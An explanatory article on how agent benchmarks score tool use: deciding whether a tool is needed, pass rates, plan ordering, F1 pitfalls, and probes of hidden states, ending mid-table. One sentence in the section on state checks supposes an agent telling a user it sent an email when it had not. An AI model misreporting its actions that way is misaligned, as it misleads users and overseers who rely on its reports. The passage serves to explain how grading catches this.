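# How agent benchmarks score tool use: awareness, pass rate and dependency order

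## Tool calls, plans and the three questions benchmarks ask

Tool use, or function calling, means letting a language model call outside software, such as a search engine, calculator or booking system, while it works on a request. An agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps, calling tools and reading their results. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Researchers have built dozens since 2023. Qu, Dai and colleagues (2024) list 33 in their survey, *Tool Learning with Large Language Models*, and warn that the list may be incomplete. The scoring rules vary considerably, but most test whether the model recognises that a request needs a tool, whether it completes the whole task, or whether it planned the right steps in an order that works.

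### The tool-use loop

A developer first gives the model a list of tools. As OpenAI's *Function calling* guide explains, each entry names the tool, describes in plain language what it does and when to use it, and specifies its arguments. A weather tool might take a city and a temperature unit. The model reads the user's request and these descriptions, then either answers directly or writes a tool call, a structured message that names one tool and gives a value for each argument.

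The developer's program, not the model, runs the function and sends the result back as text, though the model company's servers do this for some built-in tools. The model reads the result and either makes another call or writes its final answer. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this as a loop in the developer's code, which keeps running tools and sending the conversation back as long as the model's last response contains a tool call. One response can contain several calls, and OpenAI advises developers to assume that it will. A trace is the record of all the calls, results and messages in one run, and most scores in this field are computed from traces.

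*Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) traces the loop to ReAct, a 2022 prompting method in which a model alternates between a written thought, an action and an observation of the result. It also describes how evaluation later shifted from checking that a single call had valid syntax and arguments to checking that an agent completed a whole task in an interactive setting.

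Errors can occur at any point in the loop, and some are hard to see from outside. Suppose a user asks for the weather without naming a city. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the company's larger Opus models will usually ask which city the user means, while the smaller Sonnet models may guess one, such as New York. The guessed call is well formed, runs without an error, and returns an accurate report for a city the user didn't ask about.

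### A flight to Rome

One request will serve as the example from here on: "Find the cheapest flight from Oslo to Rome on 3 May, convert the price to kroner, check Rome's weather that day, and email me a summary." It breaks into four steps, each with its own tool:

- A: search for flights
- B: convert the price to kroner
- C: look up the weather
- D: send the email

Assume that the flight tool quotes prices in euros. Step B then needs the price that A returns, and D needs the results of both B and C. Step C needs nothing from the other steps, since the city and the date are already in the request. Drawn as a dependency graph, with an arrow from each step to the steps that need it first, the task has three arrows: A → B, B → D and C → D. (The email presumably mentions the flight itself too, but A already comes before D by way of B, so a fourth arrow would not rule out any further orders.)

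Four steps can be arranged in 24 orders. D has to come last and A has to come before B, so only three of those orders are valid: ABCD, ACBD and CABD. An agent that makes several calls in one response could also send A and C together, then B, then D.

By contrast, any current model can answer "What is the capital of Italy?" from training, and a search would only add delay and cost. Anthropic draws a similar line, saying that a model needs tools for actions with side effects, such as sending an email, and for fresh or private data, such as current prices or today's weather, but not for summaries, translations or general knowledge. The flight request needs tools for both reasons. Step B is a mixed case because a model can easily do the multiplication, but its training data doesn't include the current exchange rate.

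Whether a model decides to call a tool also depends on its instructions. Anthropic tells developers that a sentence in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) can make Claude call tools more or less readily, and that a setting can force a call. A score for recognising the need for a tool therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt and settings. A benchmark can't measure this ability when the setting forces a call, because the model no longer decides whether to make one.

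### Four stages, and three ways to score a plan

Qu and colleagues divide tool use into four stages and illustrate each with the same request to GPT-4 for the value in Chinese yuan of five ounces of gold plus one million Amazon shares.

1. Task planning. The model splits the request into sub-questions and works out which depend on which. GPT-4 produced three: the gold price, the share price, and the exchange rate between dollars and yuan.
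2. Tool selection. The model picks a tool for each sub-question. For gold, GPT-4 chose a metals-price service over a news feed and a source of cryptocurrency videos. Where thousands of tools are available, a separate search program usually narrows the list first.
3. Tool calling. The model fills in the arguments, here the code XAU for gold and USD for the currency.
4. Response generation. The model combines the results into an answer, in this case 941,269,495.87 yuan.

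The three sub-questions about gold and shares are independent, so the agent can answer them in any order. The flight task is harder to order because the agent cannot fill in the arguments of step B until step A returns a price.

The survey also distinguishes one-step from iterative solving. In one-step solving, the model writes out all the sub-tasks at the start and follows them regardless of what the tools return. In iterative solving, it doesn't commit to a complete plan and revises the next sub-task after each result. Researchers can score a one-step agent's plan before anything runs, but an iterative agent may leave only a trace, from which they have to infer the plan.

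For the planning stage, Qu and colleagues collect three kinds of score.

Awareness accuracy is the share of requests for which the model correctly judges whether it needs a tool. The correct answer is yes for the flight request and no for the question about Italy's capital. MetaTool is the best-known benchmark of this kind. The score doesn't measure what happens after the decision, so a model could get full marks and then search for flights to the wrong destination.

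Pass rate is the share of tasks that count as completed. The flight request passes if the user ends up with a correct summary in the inbox. ToolBench, a collection built on more than 16,000 real web services, made this score popular, using ChatGPT to decide what counted as a pass. Pass rate depends on all four stages, although the survey classifies it under planning. A task with a sound plan still fails if the model types the wrong date into the flight search, and a task can pass even when the plan is clumsy.

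Comparing a model's plan with a reference plan measures how closely its steps match those the benchmark lists as correct. TaskBench represents plans as dependency graphs and scores both the choice of tools and the dependencies between them. Researchers can compute this score without running any tools, and the comparison shows which steps were missing or misplaced. But it measures agreement with only one plan, and there may be other good ones.

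These scores may not rise and fall together, so running only the cheapest benchmark could be misleading. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared four agent designs on 200 tasks from ToolSandbox, a benchmark in which tool calls change a simulated environment. It recorded whether the agent finished each task and whether every call could execute at the point where the agent made it. With GPT-5.4 as the model, the design that followed its own unchecked plan finished the most tasks, 69%, but only 48% of its runs had no invalid calls. A design that had its plan checked before execution finished fewer tasks, but 94% of its runs had no invalid calls. Which design is better depends on what the agent is for. If it spends money or sends email, avoiding invalid calls may well matter more than finishing more tasks.

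### Precision, recall and F1

Several of these scores use the same simple arithmetic. Suppose a model receives 20 requests, 10 that need a tool and 10 that do not, and behaves as follows.

| | Needs a tool | Needs no tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls a tool | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Model answers directly | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right: (8 + 6) / 20 = 0.70. Precision is the share of the model's calls that were warranted, 8 / 12 = 0.67. Recall is the share of the requests needing a tool that got one, 8 / 10 = 0.80. A model can push up either precision or recall at the other's expense, by calling rarely or by calling all the time, so researchers often report F1, their harmonic mean:

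F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) ≈ 0.73

The harmonic mean sits closer to the lower of the two numbers, which makes it harder to get a good score from one of them alone. But a model that called a tool for all 20 requests would still have an F1 of 0.67 (recall 1, precision 0.50), not far below 0.73, without telling the two kinds of request apart. Its accuracy of 0.50 would reveal the problem, but only because the test is balanced. If 18 of the 20 requests needed a tool, calling one every time would be 90% accurate. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a similar problem in building tests for web search in Claude. A test made up only of questions that call for a search encourages a model that searches for almost everything, so Anthropic's engineers included questions the model should answer from memory, such as who founded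 Apple.

The same formulas can compare two sets of tools. Suppose the reference lists the four tools of the flight task, and an agent uses flight search, weather and email, adds a hotel search and a calendar, and takes the exchange rate from memory. Three tools are in both sets, so precision is 3 / 5 = 0.60, recall is 3 / 4 = 0.75 and F1 is 0.67. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) reports an F1 between the agent's set of tool calls and the reference set, alongside answer quality and the number of calls that ran successfully.

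Tool-set F1 ignores order, however, so an agent that used exactly the right four tools in the order DCBA, emailing the summary before looking anything up, could score 1. The same paper therefore adds a sequence score, which is the length of the longest sequence of tools that appears in the same order in both lists, gaps allowed, divided by the length of the longer list. Against a reference of ABCD, DCBA scores only 0.25. But the score can fail to separate valid orders from invalid ones when both are close to the reference. The valid order ACBD scores 0.75, and so does BACD, in which the agent tries to convert a price it does not have yet.

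### Where the verdict comes from

All of these numbers depend on a prior judgment of what is right or wrong, which can come from a reference answer, a judge model or a state check.

A reference answer is a stored solution that a program compares with the agent's output. It may be a yes-or-no label, a number or a whole plan. The comparison takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it can be far too strict. For the question about the gold and shares, the prices and exchange rate printed in the survey give 941,269,495.33 yuan. GPT-4's answer was off by about half a yuan, so a program that required an exact match would fail it. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark of scientific code, partly because the grader rejected 96.12 when the reference answer was 96.124991…. After fixes to the grading and the tasks, and with a less restrictive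 program around the model, the score was 95%. A stored answer works for the flight task only if the benchmark uses frozen flight data, because air fares change by the hour.

A judge model is a second language model that reads the agent's answer or its trace and decides whether the run succeeded. It can accept a summary in any wording and steps in an order that nobody anticipated. *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as more flexible but less reliable. A judge can give different verdicts on the same run, and its developers need to check it against human graders. Anthropic recommends letting the judge answer "Unknown" so that it doesn't make up a verdict when it has too little evidence.

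A state check is a program that tests what the run changed. In Anthropic's example, an agent tells the user it has booked a flight, and the check looks for a reservation in the database. For the Rome request, a program could look in a test mailbox for a message to the right address. This would catch an agent that claimed to have sent an email but hadn't. But it would pass an email full of made-up figures unless it also tested the contents, so the check's author has to decide which contents to test.

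Awareness and plan comparison both usually compare the model with a reference. Pass rate can use any of the three methods, and Yehudai and colleagues find that benchmarks differ in which they use. GAIA, a set of questions with short factual answers, compares the agent's answer with a stored one, while τ-Bench, which simulates airline and shop customer service, compares the final state of the environment with the correct state. Two pass rates of 70% may therefore measure quite different things. Developers can combine methods within a single task. In Anthropic's example of a refund request, a state check confirms that the refund went through, a judge model assesses whether the agent showed empathy, and a turn limit caps the conversation at ten turns.

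## Asking a model whether a request needs a tool

The most direct way to test whether a model recognises the need for a tool is to ask it. In *MetaTool Benchmark for Large Language Models*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2024) asked eight language models whether a request needs an external tool. The model sees one request and answers yes or no, without picking or calling a tool. They call the ability being tested tool usage awareness, meaning that a model turns to tools when it meets a problem it can't solve by itself.

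### Building the test

The requests that need a tool (the positives) come from ToolE, a set of 21,127 user requests built by Huang and colleagues. They collected descriptions of 390 plugins that OpenAI offered for ChatGPT at the time, and had ChatGPT and GPT-4 write requests that would call for each one, in various moods and levels of detail. In one, a user who is feeling down wants a summary of a YouTube video. Many plugins did the same job, so the researchers merged and split them into 195 tools. They then checked all the requests by hand and removed repeats, requests that named the tool, and sums simple enough for a model to do unaided.

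The awareness test uses 515 positives, which are requests from ToolE that need a tool, and 515 negatives, which are requests a model can handle alone. The negatives come from three existing datasets: instructions for ordinary language tasks, common-sense questions, and LIMA, a small collection of high-quality instructions.

Two human experts had to agree on the clear cases, such as requests for live data (tool needed) or a joke (no tool needed). For less clear cases, such as complex calculations or summaries of long texts, the researchers first gave the request to GPT-4. If GPT-4 declined or failed, they labeled the request as needing a tool. Otherwise eight models attempted it, and the researchers labeled it as not needing a tool if the experts judged that all eight had solved it well. They discarded requests that only some models could solve.

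Discarding those requests keeps the labels clean, but it also removes the cases where the decision is probably hardest. A model might also get some answers right from the style of the request alone, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote the positives while imitating plugin users, whereas the negatives come from general instruction datasets.

The prompt describes the model as an intelligent agent that should be aware of its limitations. It then lists four reasons for using tools: the request needs live or outside data, involves special inputs or outputs such as audio, goes beyond the model's abilities in some field, or calls for personalisation or interaction. The request follows, with an instruction to answer "yes" or "no" and explain briefly. Models often surrounded the answer with other text, so the researchers searched for phrases such as "might be necessary to use" and read the remaining answers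 themselves.

### What the models of 2023 scored

Huang and colleagues ran the test twice, once with no worked examples in the prompt and once with five. The models are long out of date, but their scores still show how the metrics behave. The table gives some of the published figures in per cent. The last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall. For instance, ChatGPT's recall of 88.16% with no examples means it answered yes to 454 of the 515 positives. Its precision of 69.63% implies 652 yeses in all, so it answered yes needlessly to 198 of the 515 negatives (38%).

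| Model | Examples | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Needs missed | Needless yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0 | 74.85 | 69.63 | 88.16 | 77.81 | 12 | 38 |
| ChatGPT | 5 | 79.71 | 73.98 | 91.65 | 81.87 | 8 | 32 |
| Llama2-13b | 0 | 51.94 | 80.00 | 6.21 | 11.53 | 94 | 2 |
| Llama2-7b | 5 | 50.39 | 50.55 | 99.03 | 66.93 | 1 | 97 |
| Vicuna-13b | 0 | 61.17 | 82.49 | 28.35 | 42.20 | 72 | 6 |
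| Vicuna-13b | 5 | 55.15 | 52.92 | 96.89 | 68.45 | 3 | 86 |

(Llama2 and Vicuna are families of open models, and the number gives the size in billions of parameters. Some of the published accuracies are slightly lower than precision and recall imply, perhaps because a few answers were neither yes nor no.)

ChatGPT was the only model to score above 70% on both accuracy and F1 without examples. It wrongly answered that it needed no tool to raise 3.0117 to the power of 3.82488, and that it needed one to find the four smallest perfect numbers, which appear in textbooks.

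### Why an F1 of 67 can mean almost nothing

Llama2-7b's F1 with five examples was 66.93, compared with 77.81 for ChatGPT. But MetaTool's test is balanced, like the earlier example with 20 requests, so a program that answered "yes" to all 1,030 requests would get 66.7. Llama2-7b's accuracy was roughly what random guessing would achieve.

More generally, suppose that a share b of the requests need a tool, and that a model answers yes to a share y of them without regard to their content. Its precision will be about b and its recall about y, which gives

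F1 ≈ 2by / (b + y)

On a balanced test (b = 0.5), a guesser that answers yes 4% of the time gets an F1 of about 0.07, one that answers yes half the time gets 0.50, and one that always answers yes gets 0.67. So a model with no awareness can score from 0 to 0.67, depending only on how often it says yes. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that, whatever the share of positives, a classifier that can't tell the cases apart gets its highest expected F1 by labelling everything positive.

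Llama2-13b shows the opposite bias. It answered yes only about 40 times, and about 32 of those answers were correct, so a yes was some evidence that the request needed a tool. Its accuracy was slightly higher than that of Llama2-7b with five examples, but its F1 was less than a fifth as high.

This affects Huang and colleagues' conclusion that examples generally improve awareness. When the prompt included five examples, F1 rose for all eight models, but accuracy rose for only four and fell for the other four. The clearest case is Vicuna-13b, whose F1 rose by 26 points while its accuracy fell by six. The examples seem mainly to have made that model answer yes more often.

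Balanced accuracy avoids the problem. It averages the share of requests needing a tool that got a yes and the share of requests needing no tool that got a no. The always-yes program scores (100 + 0) / 2 = 50% on any mix of requests. MetaTool's test has equal numbers of each kind, so its ordinary accuracy is already balanced accuracy. But Llama2-13b and Llama2-7b score within two points of each other on this measure, though one almost never answered yes and the other almost always did. Reporting the two error rates separately shows the difference. A developer will usually care which error is more common, because missing the need for a tool can lead to a made-up answer, while a needless call usually wastes time and money.

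F1 also depends on the share of requests that need a tool. The next table varies that share while keeping ChatGPT's two error rates (with no examples) fixed.

| Share needing a tool | F1, always yes | F1, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 25% | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 75% | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.92 |

When 90% of requests need a tool, the always-yes program has a higher F1 than ChatGPT. Balanced accuracy would be 75% for ChatGPT and 50% for the program in every row. An awareness F1 is therefore hard to interpret without the share of requests that need a tool, and F1 scores from benchmarks with different shares aren't comparable.

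The F1 score also depends on which answer counts as positive, because F1 leaves out true negatives. If "needs no tool" were the positive class, Llama2-7b's F1 with five examples would drop from 67 to at most about 6.

Fitting a threshold for when a model's answer counts as a yes can correct some of its bias towards yes or no. *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* (2025) reuses MetaTool's requests and fits such thresholds. A threshold on a signal from the model's internal state gave considerably better decisions than the model's own answers, and better ones than a threshold on the probability of "yes". Thresholds fitted on one benchmark also worked on another. A low awareness score may therefore partly reflect a bias towards one answer rather than an inability to distinguish requests that need a tool from those that don't.

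### One label, four reasons and no tool list

The awareness prompt doesn't show the model any tools. Huang and colleagues explain in a footnote that they separated the question of need from the choice of a tool so that different tool lists would not influence the answer. This is a sensible control. A model that says yes because it has spotted a weather tool in the list may be matching words, not judging its own limits. (The lists appear in MetaTool's separate tests of tool choice, one of which removes the right tool.)

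This makes the question vaguer than the one a deployed agent faces. When asked to set a reminder for a 10 a.m. meeting, ChatGPT answered that it could do so itself, as an intelligent agent. Huang and colleagues treat this as overconfidence, and for a bare language model it is. But the prompt had told the model that it was an intelligent agent without specifying what capabilities the agent had built in. In a deployed system, the developer's tool list determines which capabilities come from tools rather than from the model itself.

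The list of four reasons is a bigger concern because the experts used the same reasons to choose the positives. The test therefore partly measures whether a model can apply their criteria after reading them. A developer's prompt would not normally contain such a list. The prompt also gives reasons for using tools and none against, which may make some models more likely to answer yes. Vicuna answered yes to a request for a fun maths question for children, explaining that this might be beyond a language model's capabilities.

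Each request also has one correct answer for all models. That was defensible for eight models of similar age, because Huang and colleagues had removed the requests on which the models differed. It becomes harder to defend as models improve, since a model that reads images directly doesn't need a separate tool to extract text from a scanned page. The researchers expected this and recorded why each tool was necessary, which should make outdated labels easier to find. The alternative is to decide whether a request needs a tool based on what the particular model can do.

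### Letting models act

A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show whether a model would actually use a tool. In *WTU-EVAL*, Ning, Su and colleagues (2024) gave models real access to a translator, a calculator, a web search and a Wikipedia search, and let them decide whether to use any. Six of the eleven datasets contain tasks where a tool should help, such as arithmetic and current events. The other five contain general questions on reading comprehension, common sense and sentence completion, which a model can answer unaided. They ran eight models on both kinds of dataset, with and without access to tools.

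Tools helped the stronger models on some of the tasks meant for them. ChatGPT's accuracy on MathQA, a set of maths problems, rose from 18% to 39%, though on GSM8K, another such set, it fell from 67% to 58%. On the general questions, access to tools was a disaster:

| General dataset | ChatGPT without tools | With tools, no examples | With tools and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 89% | 6% | 76% |
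| RACE | 79% | 30% | 77% |
| PIQA | 84% | 39% | 59% |
| RTE | 78% | 12% | 50% |
| HellaSwag | 75% | 28% | 50% |

Ning and colleagues conclude that models don't know the limits of their own abilities, and that needless tool calls do serious damage. The results don't quite support the second claim, because the researchers marked any tool call on a general question as wrong. In one case, ChatGPT searched the web for where people often eat takeaway meals, and the run ended with an error saying that tools were not allowed for general data. The test therefore didn't show whether the search would have led to a right answer. Part of the drop in scores comes from this marking rule and isn't evidence that tool calls made the answers worse.

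Another part of the drop in accuracy has little to do with deciding whether to call a tool. When tools were available, the models had to write in a strict format of thoughts, actions and inputs, and they often left fields empty or repeated the same step until the run was stopped. Ning and colleagues report how often Llama2-7B called tools on three of the general datasets, which allows a rough estimate of this effect. On HellaSwag, with examples in the prompt, the model called a tool on only 5% of questions, but its accuracy was 20%, compared with 54% without tools. Even if every call turned a right answer into a wrong one, calls would explain at most 5 of the 34 points lost.

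The recovery in the last column of the table fits this explanation, since the examples showed the format as well as the decision. But the examples may not account for all of the recovery, because the prompts with examples also presented one tool at a time, while those without presented all four together.

Training a model to decide whether a request needs a tool reduced needless calls. Ning and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 4,000 examples. On PIQA with the search engine available, the model's call rate fell from 53% to 2% and its accuracy rose from 0% to 40%. They report an average gain of 14 points over three datasets, but that average is questionable because the "before" figures for BoolQ match the chat version of the model, while those for the other two datasets match the base version.

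Grading the answer both with and without the tool is a cleaner way to measure harm. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this for web search on 500 requests to describe people, places and other entities. The open model GPT-OSS-120B gave highly factual answers to 150 of them without searching. When the researchers made it search anyway, 48 of those answers (32%) dropped to a lower band of factual accuracy. Some of the drop may be noise, because answers that start in the top band can only stay there or fall. Still, it suggests that a needless search can make an answer less accurate, as well as wasting time and money.

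### Comparing answers with actions

Three studies from 2026 suggest that models often don't act on what they say about needing tools, so MetaTool's question often can't replace observing what they do.

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares how four small open models used a calculator or a search tool with and without first being asked, yes or no, whether they needed it. Asking first changed whether the model called a tool on 18% to 49% of arithmetic problems and 21% to 35% of factual questions. The models then mostly acted as they had said they would. Llama-3.1-8B said it didn't need the tool for any of the 817 factual questions and made no calls, although it had searched on 27% of them when it wasn't asked first. Because the question changes the behaviour it is supposed to predict, Cheng and colleagues name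 MetaTool among the evaluations that may diverge from realistic tool use.

Wu and colleagues asked each model whether it knew the answer or needed help, using three different wordings that didn't mention tools, and recorded in separate runs whether it searched. GPT-OSS-120B's searches largely followed its stated need. GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after reporting that it didn't need help. Llama3.2-3B searched on all 500 requests about entities, so its stated need could not have affected whether it searched.

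Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, tested 18 models on 1,076 tasks. In one condition the model named the tools a task needed without running any, and in the other it worked on the task normally. On each of the 398 tasks that needed no tool, such as translation and summarising, a model scores 1 if it names (or calls) no tools and 0 otherwise.

| Tasks that need no tool | Named no tool | Called no tool |
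|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 45% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 52% |

The first three models called tools considerably more often than their answers suggested. GPT-4.1 called them less often, so no fixed correction would predict the models' behaviour from their answers. On the 310 tasks that depended entirely on tools, nearly all the models named almost exactly the right tools, so a test made up mostly of such tasks would have missed this mismatch.

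Li and colleagues label tasks by the kind of tool involved and use the same labels for every model, so calling a translation tool counts as an error even if the translation is good. On the tasks labelled as needing no tool, GPT-5.5 called one about two thirds of the time, but a judge model still passed it on 87% of them.

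## Measuring whether this model needed this call

MetaTool's labels reflect annotators' opinions and are the same for every model. To find out when a particular model needs a tool, several research groups run the model without it and mark the requests it fails as the ones where it needs help. They then offer the tool and record whether the model calls it.

### Four outcomes

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly without a tool. When given the tool, the model calls it on 60 of the 100, including 12 of the 20 it had failed.

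| | Calls the tool | Answers directly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed (failed without the tool) | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Not needed (succeeded without it) | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The precision of the model's calls is 12 / 60 = 20%, and their recall is 12 / 20 = 60%. The model also called the tool on 48 of the 80 questions it could answer unaided, which is again 60%. Comparing these two call rates shows that the model was no more likely to call the tool when it needed it, which recall alone does not show. Calling the tool on a random 60% of questions would have done about as well.

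Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, use the same comparison to define tool overuse. Their overuse rate is the share of questions that the model can answer unaided, multiplied by the share of those on which it calls a tool anyway. In the example, that is 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48. On the maths problems of GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B had a rate above 50%, and tool use sometimes led to wrong answers on problems it could have solved alone. The researchers then trained models on solutions that explained, step by step, whether to use a tool. The trained models made 24% fewer calls and performed better. (GPT-4o helped to decide which steps needed a tool, so the training data reflected what models in general find hard, not what each trained model had failed.)

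The overuse rate counts only needless calls, so a model that never calls a tool gets a perfect score of zero, however many questions it gets wrong. A model that can answer only half of the questions on its own can't score above 50%, so a weak model may have a low rate simply because it has fewer opportunities to make needless calls.

### How often need and action disagree

Cheng and colleagues counted both kinds of error in their four models. Each model attempted every question ten times without tools, and the researchers marked the tool as needed if any of the ten answers was wrong. They then offered a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems, from 21 + 59 to chains of up to 39 numbers, and a search tool for the 817 factual questions of TruthfulQA. The mismatch rate is the share of all questions on which a model called a tool it didn't need or didn't call one it needed. The two call rates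 in the table are calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Task | Tool needed | Called when needed | Called when not needed | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Arithmetic | 14% | 76% | 45% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Arithmetic | 21% | 30% | 15% | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arithmetic | 41% | 26% | 14% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Arithmetic | 52% | 25% | 31% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | TruthfulQA | 26% | 32% | 18% | 31.1% |
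| Qwen3-4B | TruthfulQA | 31% | 40% | 34% | 41.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 28% | 43% | 21% | 30.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | TruthfulQA | 27% | 26% | 17% | 32.8% |

In seven of the eight rows, the model called the tool more often when it needed to. Llama-3.2-3B did the opposite on arithmetic. Qwen3-8B mostly erred by calling the calculator too often and the search tool too rarely, so raising or lowering its overall rate of tool calls would not fix both problems.

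The high mismatch rates are hard to interpret alone. A model that never called a tool would have a mismatch rate equal to the share of questions on which it needed one. In seven of the eight rows, that share is lower than the model's actual mismatch rate (14% against 42% for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic). Never calling would still be a bad policy, because it would leave all the wrong answers uncorrected. It often gets a lower mismatch rate because a needless calculator call and a missed one count equally.

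### Needing a tool and benefiting from it

A model that fails without a tool may also fail with it. Wu and colleagues therefore ran each request without the tool, with a forced call, and with the model free to choose. They say that a model truly needs the tool if its score without it falls below an acceptable level. The tool's true utility is the score with the tool minus the score without it. They compare these with perceived need, which is what the model says when asked whether it needs help, and perceived utility, which they infer from whether it makes a call. (This last inference is loose, since a model may call a tool out of habit.)

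GPT-OSS-120B needed a web search for 350 of the 500 requests about entities. Forcing it to search moved only 154 of those 350 answers (44%) into a higher band of factual accuracy. The next table gives average scores on this task for four of the seven models and, in brackets, the share of requests on which each model searched.

| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides | Best choice in hindsight |
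|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

GPT-5.5 searched on about a third of the requests and did no better on average than if it had never searched. The last column suggests that better decisions could have raised its score by nine points, but this is probably an overestimate. The calculation takes the better of two scores for each request, so it would show a gain even if searching only added random variation. Wu and colleagues present the result as an upper bound, not as a policy that anyone could follow.

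*ToolVision* (2026) uses the distinction between need and benefit to train a model that works with images. It samples sixteen answers to each question with tools disabled, to find the questions on which the model is unreliable. It then makes the tools optional and rewards their use only on questions where most correct answers come from attempts that used a tool, which excludes questions that the model fails with or without tools.

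### Reading need from inside the model

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces When2Tool, a benchmark that varies how much help a model needs. Fifteen of its 18 environments pose single-step tasks, and the other three require chains of three dependent calls. The tasks cover calculations, facts, and procedures that are tedious to trace by hand, at three levels of difficulty. Easy tasks include 235 × 48 and the capital of France. Hard ones include arithmetic with numbers in the trillions and questions about invented places that no model could have learned about. Without tools, six open models from the Qwen3 and Llama families averaged 69% on easy tasks, 54% on medium ones and 15.5% on hard ones.

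The models called tools far too often. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling the models that calls were expensive often reduced useful calls as well as needless ones. Qwen3-4B's calls on the single-step tasks fell from 2,118 to 484, but its accuracy also fell by 18.5 points. Asking the models to reason first about whether they needed a tool worked badly for both Llama models, which wrote that they would call one and then failed to produce a valid call.

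Sun and colleagues then trained a probe for each model. A probe is a simple classifier, and its input here was the model's hidden state, the numbers the model has computed internally by the end of the request, before it writes anything. They labeled each training task by whether the model had failed it without tools. Given one task that needed a tool and one that did not, the probes ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time. Based on the probe's prediction, they began the model's reply with a sentence saying either that it could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool.

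Across the six models, the method cut calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by an average of 1.7 percentage points. But accuracy rose by 5.2 points for Llama-3.3-70B and fell by 9.8 for Llama-3.1-8B, so developers would have to test the method on the model they plan to use.

### Do models know when they need a tool?

Sun and colleagues conclude that models already encode when they need a tool but fail to act on that information. Cheng and colleagues, who agree, trained one probe to predict whether the model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. In the model's last layers, at the point where it begins its reply, the two probes relied on almost unrelated signals. In most mismatches, the need probe was right and the model did the opposite. When the researchers used the need probe to force or block calls, Qwen3-8B's mismatch rate fell from 42% to 9% on arithmetic and from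 30% to 20% on TruthfulQA.

Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic, partly because they judge models by what the models say and do. On that evidence, they find that models judge both need and benefit unreliably. Their probes predicted need better than most models' statements did, but predicted benefit poorly. This makes sense, because benefit also depends on the quality of the tool's results and on whether the model can use them. A model can therefore need a tool without benefiting from it. When Mistral3.1-24B followed the probe for need on a set of hard maths problems, its calculator use rose from 5% to 43% of problems and its score fell from 0.51 to 0.43.

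The disagreement is largely about what counts as knowing. A successful probe shows that a classifier trained on hundreds of labelled outcomes can extract information about need from the hidden state, but not that the model can use this information. The probe could also be relying on surface cues. Hard arithmetic problems are usually long, so a probe could do well by detecting length. Cheng and colleagues' probes worked less well on TruthfulQA, where hard questions look much like easy ones. When Sun and colleagues trained a probe only to separate easy tasks from hard ones, it gave an accuracy of 82.2% at a similar number of calls, compared with 84.8% for the probe trained on need. They acknowledge that their probe may depend partly on surface cues to difficulty.

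Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, although they used fixed labels for whether a call was needed. They could predict needless and missed calls from a small share of a model's neurons, but random sets of the same size worked almost as well. Altering the neurons their detector relied on most had no clearer effect on the model's calls than altering control neurons, so neurons that help predict these errors don't necessarily cause them.

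The three May 2026 papers support a weaker claim, that models carry usable information about whether they need a call, but their words and actions often don't reflect it. This helps developers who can read a model's hidden states, but those who use a closed model through its maker's servers usually can't. GPT-5.5 is the only closed model in the three papers, and the evidence about it is limited to what it said and did.

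### A tool score that mostly measures success

Some benchmarks combine the decision to call a tool with the outcome of the task. Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OSWorld-MCP*, tested agents that operate a computer and can choose at each step between clicking or typing and calling a tool. Human reviewers divided the 361 tasks into 250 that a tool would make more efficient and 111 that it would not. The benchmark's Tool Invocation Rate is

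TIR = (tasks in the first group completed with a tool + tasks in the second group completed without one) / all tasks

Jia and colleagues say this rate measures an agent's ability to decide when to use a tool. But a task counts only if the agent completes it, so the rate cannot exceed the agent's accuracy. An agent that made the right choice every time but completed only 40% of its tasks would score 40%.

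Dividing the rate by accuracy gives the share of *completed* tasks on which the agent made the expected choice. These are the results with a limit of 50 steps:

| Agent | Accuracy | TIR | TIR / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
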